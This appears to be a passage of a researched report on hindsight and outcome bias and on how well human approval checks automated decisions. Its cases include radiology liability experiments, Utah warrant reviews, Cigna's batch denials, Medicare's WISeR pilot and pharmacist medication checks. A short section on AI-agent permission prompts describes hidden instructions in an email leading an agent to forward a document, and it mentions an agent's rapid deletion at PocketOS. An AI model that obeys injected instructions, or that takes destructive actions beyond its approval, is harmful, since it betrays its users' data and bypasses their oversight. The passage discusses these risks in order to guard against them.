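### How large are the effects?

Researchers often compare such experiments using *Cohen's d*, which measures the gap between two groups relative to the variation within them. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who do not.

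An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an effect equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. The researchers called this small and thought the bias less worrying than others had assumed. They calculated that it would change nobody's decision in some situations but might change the decisions of up to 27% of people in others.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures. In one failure, *Hindsight Bias*, 431 Brazilian participants showed an effect of only 0.12. The other has a very similar description and may not be independent.

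Whether a study finds hindsight bias can also depend on which question people answer. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable afterwards than before.

The evidence for outcome bias has held up better, though it comes from fewer settings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (*d* = 1.10). The effect was smaller when the patient had made the decision (*d* = 0.77). Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought outcomes should count, so many may have been applying a standard they believed in. But even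 among the 44 who said outcomes should not count, ratings of the decision were higher when the operation succeeded.

Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from this bias. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 psychology students and 49 forensic professionals how likely a man was to reoffend after serving a sentence for killing his mother. Learning that he had later committed a violent offence raised the students' ratings significantly but not the professionals'. But only 14 professionals rated the case without that information, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Caplan's anaesthetists were also experts, yet knowing the outcome affected their judgements.

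### Blame when a doctor disagrees with AI

Knowing what an AI system advised can also change how people judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, published in March 2026. The table gives the results for a missed brain bleed.

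| What the jurors read | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the warning | Nearly 75% |
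| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the warning | 53% |

The patient came to harm in every version, so these experiments do not measure outcome bias. Measuring it would require a version in which the radiologist dismisses the same warning and the patient turns out to be healthy.

Jurors could reasonably consider the AI's warning, since the radiologist had it at the time. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI gives false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those along with 98 healthy scans. About 84% of its warnings are then false, and a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right. But jurors will see only cases in which the warning was correct, because a healthy patient has no reason to sue.

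Telling jurors about the AI's errors reduced blame when the AI had also missed the bleed. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks that without this information people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

In the 2026 experiment, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion whether they read the scan once or twice, but jurors apparently gave credit for the extra care. A first reading without the AI's advice might also make the diagnosis more accurate, but the experiment measured only blame. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading the scan twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

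People may also shift blame from software to the humans involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided the fault for accidental harms involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. About a third of them assigned some fault to the AI system. When these jurors learned that the system could not legally bear any fault and had to divide it again, they often moved the system's share to the victim and the person using the AI. An internal review that looks only for a person at fault could similarly blame an approver for a software error.

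### What happens when only failures are reviewed?

Baron and Hershey observe that we do not usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. This can have a large effect even if reviewers are unbiased. In an invented example, people make 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are careless. Careful decisions end badly 2% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time.

| | Ended badly | Ended well | Total |
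|---|---|---|---|
| Careful decisions | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Careless decisions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

If the organisation reviews only the 280 cases that ended badly, it never sees 900 of the 1,000 careless decisions, and the people who made them may conclude that their methods work. Of the 280 cases it does review, 180 involved careful decisions, so a reviewer who treats every bad outcome as proof of a mistake will wrongly blame someone in those 180.

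Blaming individuals can also make it harder to fix the system. Fischhoff argues that limited information makes some surprises inevitable, and that criticising the people involved without improving the fallible system they work in is unfair and self-defeating. Reviewers who think an accident was easy to predict may tell staff to be more careful when better information or a longer waiting period would have helped more.

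### Defensive decisions

People who expect harsh judgment after a bad outcome may take too many precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski predicted this for anyone who might face a negligence claim. However, their bridge example shows that the effect depends on whether the person deciding also pays for the precautions. If the yearly chance of a flood is 5%, a city that has to pay for every flood will pay $50,000 a year on average, so it saves money by not hiring the $100,000 operator. A city official might hire one anyway, since the official could lose their job over a flood but does not pay the operator's wages.

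Officials who approve automated decisions are safer holding a payment if auditors criticise them for every payment to an ineligible claimant but nobody checks how long eligible people waited. Officials could instead lean towards approving payments in an agency where wrongful refusals attract the most attention.

Doctors who use AI may protect themselves by agreeing with it. In the 2025 experiment, a radiologist who missed the bleed faced much less blame if the AI had missed it too. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists a reason not to disagree, and that patients then have unnecessary tests. This differs from automation bias, because a doctor may doubt the AI's advice and still follow it, but both make human review a less useful check.

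*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. All worried that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One also worried about having to record whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, because someone could later challenge their reason. These interviews show that doctors think about liability, but not how often it changes what they do.

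### When is an outcome good evidence?

Defenders of judging by results can reply that bad outcomes are more common after bad decisions. In the invented example, 10% of all decisions were careless, but careless decisions made up 36% of those that ended badly (100 out of 280). A bad outcome is therefore a good reason to open the file. But once reviewers can see from the file how the person made the decision, they learn nothing more from the outcome about how careful that person was.

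Baron and Hershey explain that if the decision-maker had information the reviewer lacks, the outcome is a clue to that information. For example, if an official approved a payment and left no notes, a later fraud makes it somewhat more likely that the official ignored a warning sign. The students in their experiments had all the relevant information, so the outcome should not have changed their ratings.

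Outcomes can also improve future decisions. After a flood in the bridge's first winter, the city should raise its estimate of the risk, and it might then be right to hire an operator for the second winter. But it would be a mistake to judge the first decision as if the city had known the flood was coming.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the planning committee might have been the biased group, since people may underestimate the risk of something that has not happened yet. The jurors' estimates could then have been closer to the truth. But courts in negligence cases are supposed to judge people by what seemed reasonable before the accident, so even a more accurate estimate made afterwards would be the wrong standard.

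*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, finds that courts have no systematic way of deciding when the result of a decision is evidence of its quality.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to warn reviewers, but there is little evidence that this helps. In Kamin and Rachlinski's third group, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these 25 jurors, 14 (56%) still held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct what they could have known at the time might.

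The experiment by Weber and colleagues is an exception among the newer results. Telling students to ignore the later offence reduced their bias, but only 16 students received that instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies in which requiring people to write down why events might have gone differently reduced the bias without removing it, so a review form could reasonably ask for such reasons.

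Hiding the outcome from reviewers has the strongest support. They cannot be swayed by a result they do not know, and the experiments show how much judgments change when people learn it. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends that an independent panel assess a patient's care without knowing the outcome. It notes that radiologists read chest X-rays differently when they know what happened to the patient.

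Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is difficult because the existence of a review can give it away. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before hearing about the harm, but jurors would still guess that there had been an accident. An organisation has more freedom than a court. It can give one reviewer only the information available when the decision was made, and let someone else who knows the outcome decide what to do for the person affected.

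Mixing in cases that ended well makes the outcome harder for reviewers to guess. If the organisation in the invented example added 280 randomly chosen successes to its 280 failures, reviewers could no longer assume that a case they were given had gone wrong. The added cases would also include about 26 careless decisions that nobody would otherwise have examined.

Experiments support mixing only indirectly. Baron and Hershey's first group of students saw both endings of each case and gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person one ending and found a larger effect, though the two designs are hard to compare. Real reviewers would not see the same case twice with different endings, so they might benefit less from mixing.

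Recording reasons when a decision is made protects against faulty memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked later what they had estimated, they remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. A note written on the day of the decision, including the estimated risk and the alternatives considered, would show what the decision-maker thought.

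Good records do not stop reviewers from being biased. The students in the bypass experiment had complete information and were still biased. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating reduced outcome bias. Records may help in the same way if reviewers have to read the decision-maker's reasons first. But if staff expect their notes to be used against them, they may write whatever is easiest to defend.

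Luck matters less when reviewers judge many decisions together. If the careful and careless approvers from the invented example each handled 1,000 cases, the careful one would have about 20 bad outcomes and the careless one about 100, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. With only 20 cases each, the careless approver would have one bad outcome or none about 39% of the time, and could easily look as good as the careful one.

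The support for this remedy comes from statistics, not from experiments with reviewers. The remedy works only if the approvers handle similar cases or someone adjusts for differences in risk, as hospitals do when they monitor deaths after surgery. Group results cannot show whether a particular decision was sound, so a person who has been harmed still needs someone to review their file.

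## How much does human approval catch, and what does it cost?

An approver decides before anyone knows how the case will turn out, so hindsight bias cannot affect the decision. But prior approval stops errors only if the approver examines the case. Approval given without real examination, called *nominal approval*, can be hard to tell from careful approval because the record shows the same signature in both cases.

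### How approval becomes nominal

The simplest cause is volume. An employee who needs five minutes to check a decision properly can check 84 in a seven-hour day. If the software produces 800 a day, the employee has about half a minute for each.

More time does not remove *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The software has already given an answer, and checking it can seem pointless when the software is usually right.

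Rare errors make this worse. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, so someone who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. A careful approver who spots nine of the errors but also doubts 5% of the correct decisions will raise about 59 objections, about 50 of them mistaken. Someone who keeps hearing that the software was right may stop objecting.

Managers may not notice the difference between a careful review and a cursory one. A signature records that someone approved the decision, but usually not which documents they opened or for how long. If approvers rarely object, the software may be accurate or the approvers may have stopped checking.

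### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's courts kept an unusually detailed record of search warrant approvals. To get a warrant, a police officer submits a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it justifies the search. Officers rather than software write these requests, but the judge has the same task as anyone who approves a steady flow of proposed decisions. The judge is also independent of the police and free to refuse.

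*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that officers submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened and decided each application. Of the applications that were not withdrawn, judges approved more than 93% on first submission and more than 98% eventually.

| Outcome | Submissions | Median review time |
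|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

About one in ten reviews took a minute or less. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, so a judge who read all of it in the median time would have read about 346 words a minute, while adults typically read non-fiction at 238. Some judges may well read that fast, but reviews of long affidavits took hardly any longer than reviews of short ones (the correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers concluded that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. Routine drink-driving warrants explain little of these short review times, because leaving them out raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

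Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that the data contained inaccuracies it had pointed out almost a year before publication, and that its own records show judges spending an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average does not contradict a three-minute median, because a few applications that stay open for hours raise the mean a great deal, and a judge may have been doing something else for much of that time. In the study's own data, the mean was about nine minutes without 17 extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them.

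The number of bad applications the judges caught is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many they should have refused. If officers mostly submit sound applications, a 98% approval rate could be correct. The check had some effect, since judges refused about 6.6% of submissions and officers often revised an application before the judge accepted it. But when the researchers read 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved, they found several with very weak grounds. One let police take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, although the affidavit did not explain what the DNA would prove.

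Approval also depended on which judge was on duty. Within some districts, one judge's approval rate was 15 or 20 percentage points higher than another's. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge took over, so the weakest requests may have gone to the judges least likely to refuse them.

Reading more carefully would have taken each judge little time. At nine minutes each, the reviews add up to about 5,000 hours, or roughly 15 hours a year for each of the 119 judges. Interruptions are probably the larger burden, because a judge on warrant duty also handles arrests, bail and protective orders, often late at night.

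### Cigna's batch denials

The health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to find claims for treatments that did not match preset criteria. A doctor then had to sign the denial. Patients suing the company allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that doctors could deny claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), the case cites reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

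If doctors signed whole batches, the 1.2-second figure is the total signing time divided by the number of denials, not the time anyone spent reading a file. The total was about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each denial would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 full-time doctors for those two months.

Cigna has defended PxDx as a standard review similar to those other insurers use, according to *Cigna sued over algorithm allegedly used to deny claims*. This defence has some merit, because if a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, spotting a mismatch may take little medical judgement. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and it will not help a patient whose clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code.

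No court has yet decided whether these signatures amounted to the review Cigna had promised. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, partly because Cigna's rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

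One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the other two to ask to represent all affected patients. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, and an existing trial date of 30 November 2027.

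### Do approvers correct the software's mistakes?

Neither the warrant study nor the Cigna figures measure how often an approver corrects a wrong recommendation. The blood pressure claims at the US veterans' department and the fraud findings in Michigan come closer, because many of them turned out to be wrong even though a person had been involved.

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such failures are typical. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, so adding a person can be enough to make a system permissible. Yet in Green's assessment, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect.

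Green's second, more serious criticism is that an agency may adopt a faulty system because a person will check its output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. On this view, a weak check can be worse than none because it makes the system look safe.

American search law has a comparable effect. Even after a court finds that a judge should not have approved a warrant, prosecutors can often still use what the police found, as long as the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

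One answer to Green is that an imperfect check still prevents harm. If software makes 100 wrong decisions a month and approvers stop 40 of them, 40 people are better off. This is a strong reply when the agency would have used the software anyway. But suppose the agency replaced a manual process that made 30 wrong decisions a month, and did so only because managers trusted the approvers. The public then suffers 60 wrong decisions a month instead of 30. The disagreement is largely about which situation is more common, and the answer probably differs from agency to agency.

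Poor results may also reflect poor conditions. The differences among Utah's judges suggest that the quality of approval can change, and an agency can give its approvers more time or better evidence. A person may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as recognising a hardship that the rule-makers did not foresee.

Green wants people to stay involved in decisions, and would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not use the system without approval. This is also prior approval, but it would apply once to the whole system. That would avoid the problem of volume, though reviewers could still miss a fault that appears only in use.

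### Permission prompts for AI agents

Some AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, send a message or change a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right time to decide whether an action is allowed is when the agent is about to act on another system. Whoever grants a general permission at the start of a task cannot anticipate everything the agent will do.

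Asking a person to approve every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 200 actions and the user spends ten seconds on each prompt, approval takes about 33 minutes. Many of the prompts will be for harmless steps such as opening a file, and that kind of repetition leads to nominal approval.

A prompt can also leave out what the user most needs to know. If an agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and then tries to forward a document, the prompt may show the forwarding but not the email that caused it. A user who judges one step at a time can miss what the steps do together. Reading a customer list and uploading a file may each be acceptable, but not if the file is the customer list. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify limiting such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems.

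A user can instead let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This may be at least as careful as clicking through 200 prompts, because the user can follow the task as a whole. It works badly for actions as fast as the deletion at PocketOS.

The share of prompts that users accept would not show which method is safer. A 95% acceptance rate could result from a reliable agent or from users who accept prompts without reading them, just as a high approval rate for warrants could result from good applications or hasty judges.

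### Why incident counts do not measure approval

Public databases of AI incidents record actual harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three of these databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. Half of these 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing.

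The study classified the 1,901 incidents by the kind of harm, who suffered it, how it arose and which organisation provided or used the system. It did not classify them by whether a person had approved the decision, so they cannot be used to estimate how often harm followed human approval.

Even a database that recorded this would provide little evidence of how well approval works. When an approver stops an error, there is usually no incident to record. Companies themselves also reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study, so harm that outsiders don't notice may never enter a database.

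The totals can also mislead when most systems require approval. Suppose 900 systems require approval and 1% of them cause an incident, while 100 systems have no approver and 2% cause one. The systems that require approval would have half the incident rate but account for nine of the eleven incidents. Someone who looked only at the incidents could conclude that approval was useless.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

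The drawbacks of checking are easier to see in WISeR, a pilot programme that Medicare began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission before treating a patient, but in these six states 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, now go through an extra review. Private companies contracted by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, use AI to carry out this review.

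Providers can ask for prior authorization, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Treating first spares the patient the wait, but the provider may not be paid. In both cases, a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay, according to CMS, as quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). The clinician's decision is the prior approval here, because it comes between the software's assessment and the denial.

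The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for records of the programme in January and sued for them in March (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages. The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but EFF found that they missed this deadline for a significant number and that one request waited 83 days. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

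In October, EFF released over 800 more pages of records, including warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). The details in this table come from Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

| Company and state | Problem raised by CMS |
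|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working a month after its planned opening |

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

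Much of the burden fell on patients, who waited longer for care. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. They said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. A Democratic senator published the survey, and hospitals have their own reasons to dislike the programme, but CMS's letters also describe long delays. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

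PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of these delays to portal failures in Ohio and billing mismatches in Arizona, so clinicians did not necessarily cause them. In any approval system, patients wait when requests or answers don't get through, however quickly the reviewer works.

In Ohio, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every prior authorization request until the software was ready. If it did so, doctors still had to file paperwork for a review that could not stop any unnecessary procedures.

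CMS argues that the programme targets services prone to fraud or of little value to patients, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted. It has left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excluded emergency care. Its officials expected approval rates to start below those of Medicare Advantage and to rise as doctors learned what documents to send. If the reviews prevent enough useless or harmful procedures, some delay could be worthwhile. But the records give only the number of requests the companies denied, without establishing how many of those denials were right, and Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether patients lost care they needed.

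Approval rates from Texas are weak evidence of how many mistakes human reviewers caught. AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, reports that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage. If clinicians made the whole difference, they approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first. The evidence is weak because Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes the 62% and 84% figures differently.

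The companies' pay may discourage careful approval. They receive a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. They lose the payment for a denial if the patient wins an appeal, and EFF found that poor quality scores reduce their pay rates by only 5–10%. If patients appealed 11.5% of denials, as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, a company would keep its payment on at least 88% of its denials, including wrong ones that nobody disputed.

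A House committee voted in June to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate declined to take up a resolution to repeal the programme. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### When does approval work?

Approvers need enough time for the check they are supposed to make. Utah's judges spent more than twice as long on refusals as on approvals, which suggests that finding and explaining a fault takes longer than agreeing. A target based on the average approval time therefore discourages refusals.

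Approvers also need information from outside the system they are checking, such as the medical records behind the veterans' blood pressure summaries. A Utah judge usually sees only the officer's account and may have no way to tell that a statement in it is false. Asking approvers for their own view before they see the software's answer might reduce automation bias, though it takes longer.

An approver who finds a mistake must be able to act on it, which the staff in Michigan and the aged-care assessors in Australia could not do. Formal authority may not be enough if refusing is risky, as it reportedly was for staff at naviHealth.

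There have to be enough approvers for the number of cases. Cigna could have hired dozens more doctors or sent them fewer claims, for example by letting software pay the cheapest claims and sending doctors only the expensive or unusual ones. Hospital pharmacists, who check medication orders before patients receive the drugs, face the same problem.

An organisation can test its approvers by adding cases it knows are wrong, provided none of them takes effect. If the approvers stop 12 of 40 such cases, their catch rate is about 30%. In the first invented case of the loss model, lowering the catch rate from 50% to 30% would cut the maximum value of approval from £44 to £24 per decision. If the approvers caught nothing, the agency would do better to rely on the slow later review, even if approval were free.

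## What does the pharmacist's check of medication orders show?

In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally has to approve a drug order before a nurse can take the drug from storage. Hospitals require this prior approval for almost all drug orders, so they have had to decide how to keep the check fast, when staff may skip it, and who reviews the skipped cases afterwards. A doctor usually makes the order rather than software, but a machine then releases the drug, and the pharmacist has the same task as other approvers.

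### From the order to the patient

Suppose a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient on a ward by entering the drug, dose, route and frequency in the electronic record. Software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and test results and may show a warning, which the doctor can dismiss.

The order then goes to a pharmacist. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist considers the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, the dose, and the length of treatment. The pharmacist also looks for duplication, such as two blood thinners ordered by different doctors. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the prescriber before releasing the drug.

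Many wards keep their drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that normally gives a nurse only what a pharmacist has approved for that patient. The nurse checks the drug against the order and the label, gives it to the patient, and watches for a bad reaction. An *override* lets the nurse take a drug from the cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

Hospitals also use "override" to mean dismissing a software warning. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from several countries in which clinicians dismissed between 62% and 95% of warnings. Judging by these figures, warnings alone seem to stop few orders, though many of the warnings may have been useless.

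### The rules changed in 2026

The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits hospitals, and many hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. Until the end of 2025, it required a pharmacist to review every medication order before anyone took the drug from a cabinet or ward stock. The two exceptions were urgent situations in which a delay would harm the patient, and cases in which a doctor or other licensed practitioner controlled the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug, as an anaesthetist does during an operation.

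On 1 January 2026 the organisation deleted this requirement and its list of what pharmacists had to check. It was rewriting its standards to follow the wording of federal regulations, and removed 48% of the individual requirements for hospitals. Hospitals must now control and distribute drugs "in accordance with federal and state laws and accepted standards of practice".

Pharmacists still have to check medication orders. The Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* for 2026 tells inspectors to ask how the pharmacy reviews orders before the first dose, and what evidence it has. The Joint Commission (2025) also said the rewrite introduced no new concepts. However, a hospital can no longer cite a numbered requirement that lists the exceptions.

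The federal regulation is just as general. It requires hospitals to distribute drugs according to applicable standards of practice and to have a pharmacist supervise dispensing, but does not expressly require a pharmacist to approve each order. Inspectors look for that approval because they treat it as the accepted standard of practice.

Emergency departments could apply both of the old exceptions broadly. A nurse could give a drug ordered by a doctor who was not at the bedside, as long as the doctor was available to step in immediately. This broadened the exception for prescribers who control the whole process, because the doctor no longer prepared or gave the drug.

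### Who reviews the exceptions?

Hospitals have to follow up some skipped checks more thoroughly than others. The rewrite kept these requirements, and the Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications* lists them among its national goals.

| Why no pharmacist checked the order first | Check before the drug is given | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy was closed | Another qualified professional reviews the order | A pharmacist reviews every order as soon as one is available |
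| A nurse used an override | The nurse's own checks | The hospital decides which types of override to review and how often |

Under the rule on overrides, hospitals do not have to review all of them. If the aim is to deter misuse, overrides should be reviewed more fully than drugs removed while the pharmacy is closed, because a nurse chooses to use an override but does not control the pharmacy's hours. Reviewing every override could take pharmacists away from checking new orders, but software could reduce the work by matching orders to the cabinet's existing records of who took which drug and when. A pharmacist would then look only at removals that don't match an order.

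Nurses also use overrides when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on dispensing cabinets, describes studies that attribute these overrides to queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits. One suggested remedy is to make the nurse select a medical reason before the cabinet opens. Managers could use the reasons to see where the ordinary process is too slow, though a nurse in a hurry could pick any reason that opens the cabinet.

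### How much does the check catch?

Jeong and colleagues studied blood thinners at three large hospitals in South Korea. At the first, where pharmacists review every order in advance, they found errors in 812 of 75,200 orders for these drugs in 2020, or about one in 93. If each check took a minute, pharmacists would have spent about an hour and a half for every error they found.

Pharmacists probably missed other errors. On two days in 2024, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed every order for these drugs at the same hospital and found errors in 12 of 466, or 2.6%. If the true error rate was the same in both years, the routine check caught about 42% of the errors that the closer review would have found. But 12 errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%.

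The share of orders that pharmacists question depends heavily on the setting. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* reports that pharmacists at an online service in western China declined to approve 81,152 of 552,121 prescriptions, or 15%. The doctor could then change or confirm the prescription, so not all of these were errors. A second check, when pharmacists dispensed the drugs, found only six mistakes in the first review, including the approval of a prescription for 0.01 of a tablet. That is implausibly few compared with the Korean results, so the second check probably missed many more.

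Counts of reported errors are even less reliable. In *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, staff reported five prescribing errors in 164,794 orders before the cabinets were installed and three in 171,121 afterwards. The error rate before the cabinets was about 1/350 of the rate Korean pharmacists found in routine checks. Blood thinners are unusually easy to prescribe wrongly, but the gap is so large that staff must have left many errors unreported.

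A correct order can also go wrong after the pharmacist approves it. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* found at least one error in 19.5% of 1,490 drug administrations before the hospital introduced individually packaged doses and barcode scanning, and in 15.8% of 1,630 afterward. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the improvement.

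None of these studies compares similar patients with and without a pharmacist's prior check. They show that pharmacists find real errors in advance, but not how many injuries the check prevents.

### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, an elderly woman with bleeding in the brain was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was alert and had asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. According to the federal inspection report, CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a doctor's order for the sedative Versed entered the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. At 2:59, a nurse used an override to take vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

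WBIR reports that the nurse could not find Versed in the cabinet, started an override, typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the list. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the nurse put the vial in a bag, labelled the bag as Versed, gave the injection in the scanning area and left. Other staff later resuscitated the patient, but too late to prevent brain death, and she died after coming off life support.

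Vanderbilt's policy let staff skip the pharmacist's check only if a delay would harm the patient. A sedative for a scan did not meet that condition, and the pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes earlier, so the nurse had no approval to wait for. The medication cabinet allowed the override even though the policy did not permit it.

Nobody had ordered vecuronium, so a pharmacist had no order to check, either at the time of the override or later. The federal report quotes an official of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices who warned that staff sometimes use overrides without an order.

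Several other barriers failed too.

| Barrier | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The cabinet's search screen | Two letters were enough to bring up a paralysing drug |
| The label | The nurse did not notice that it named a different drug |
| The form of the drug | Vecuronium was a powder that needed mixing, whereas Versed comes as a liquid |
| Watching the patient | The nurse left, and the hospital's drug policies gave no guidance on how to monitor patients |

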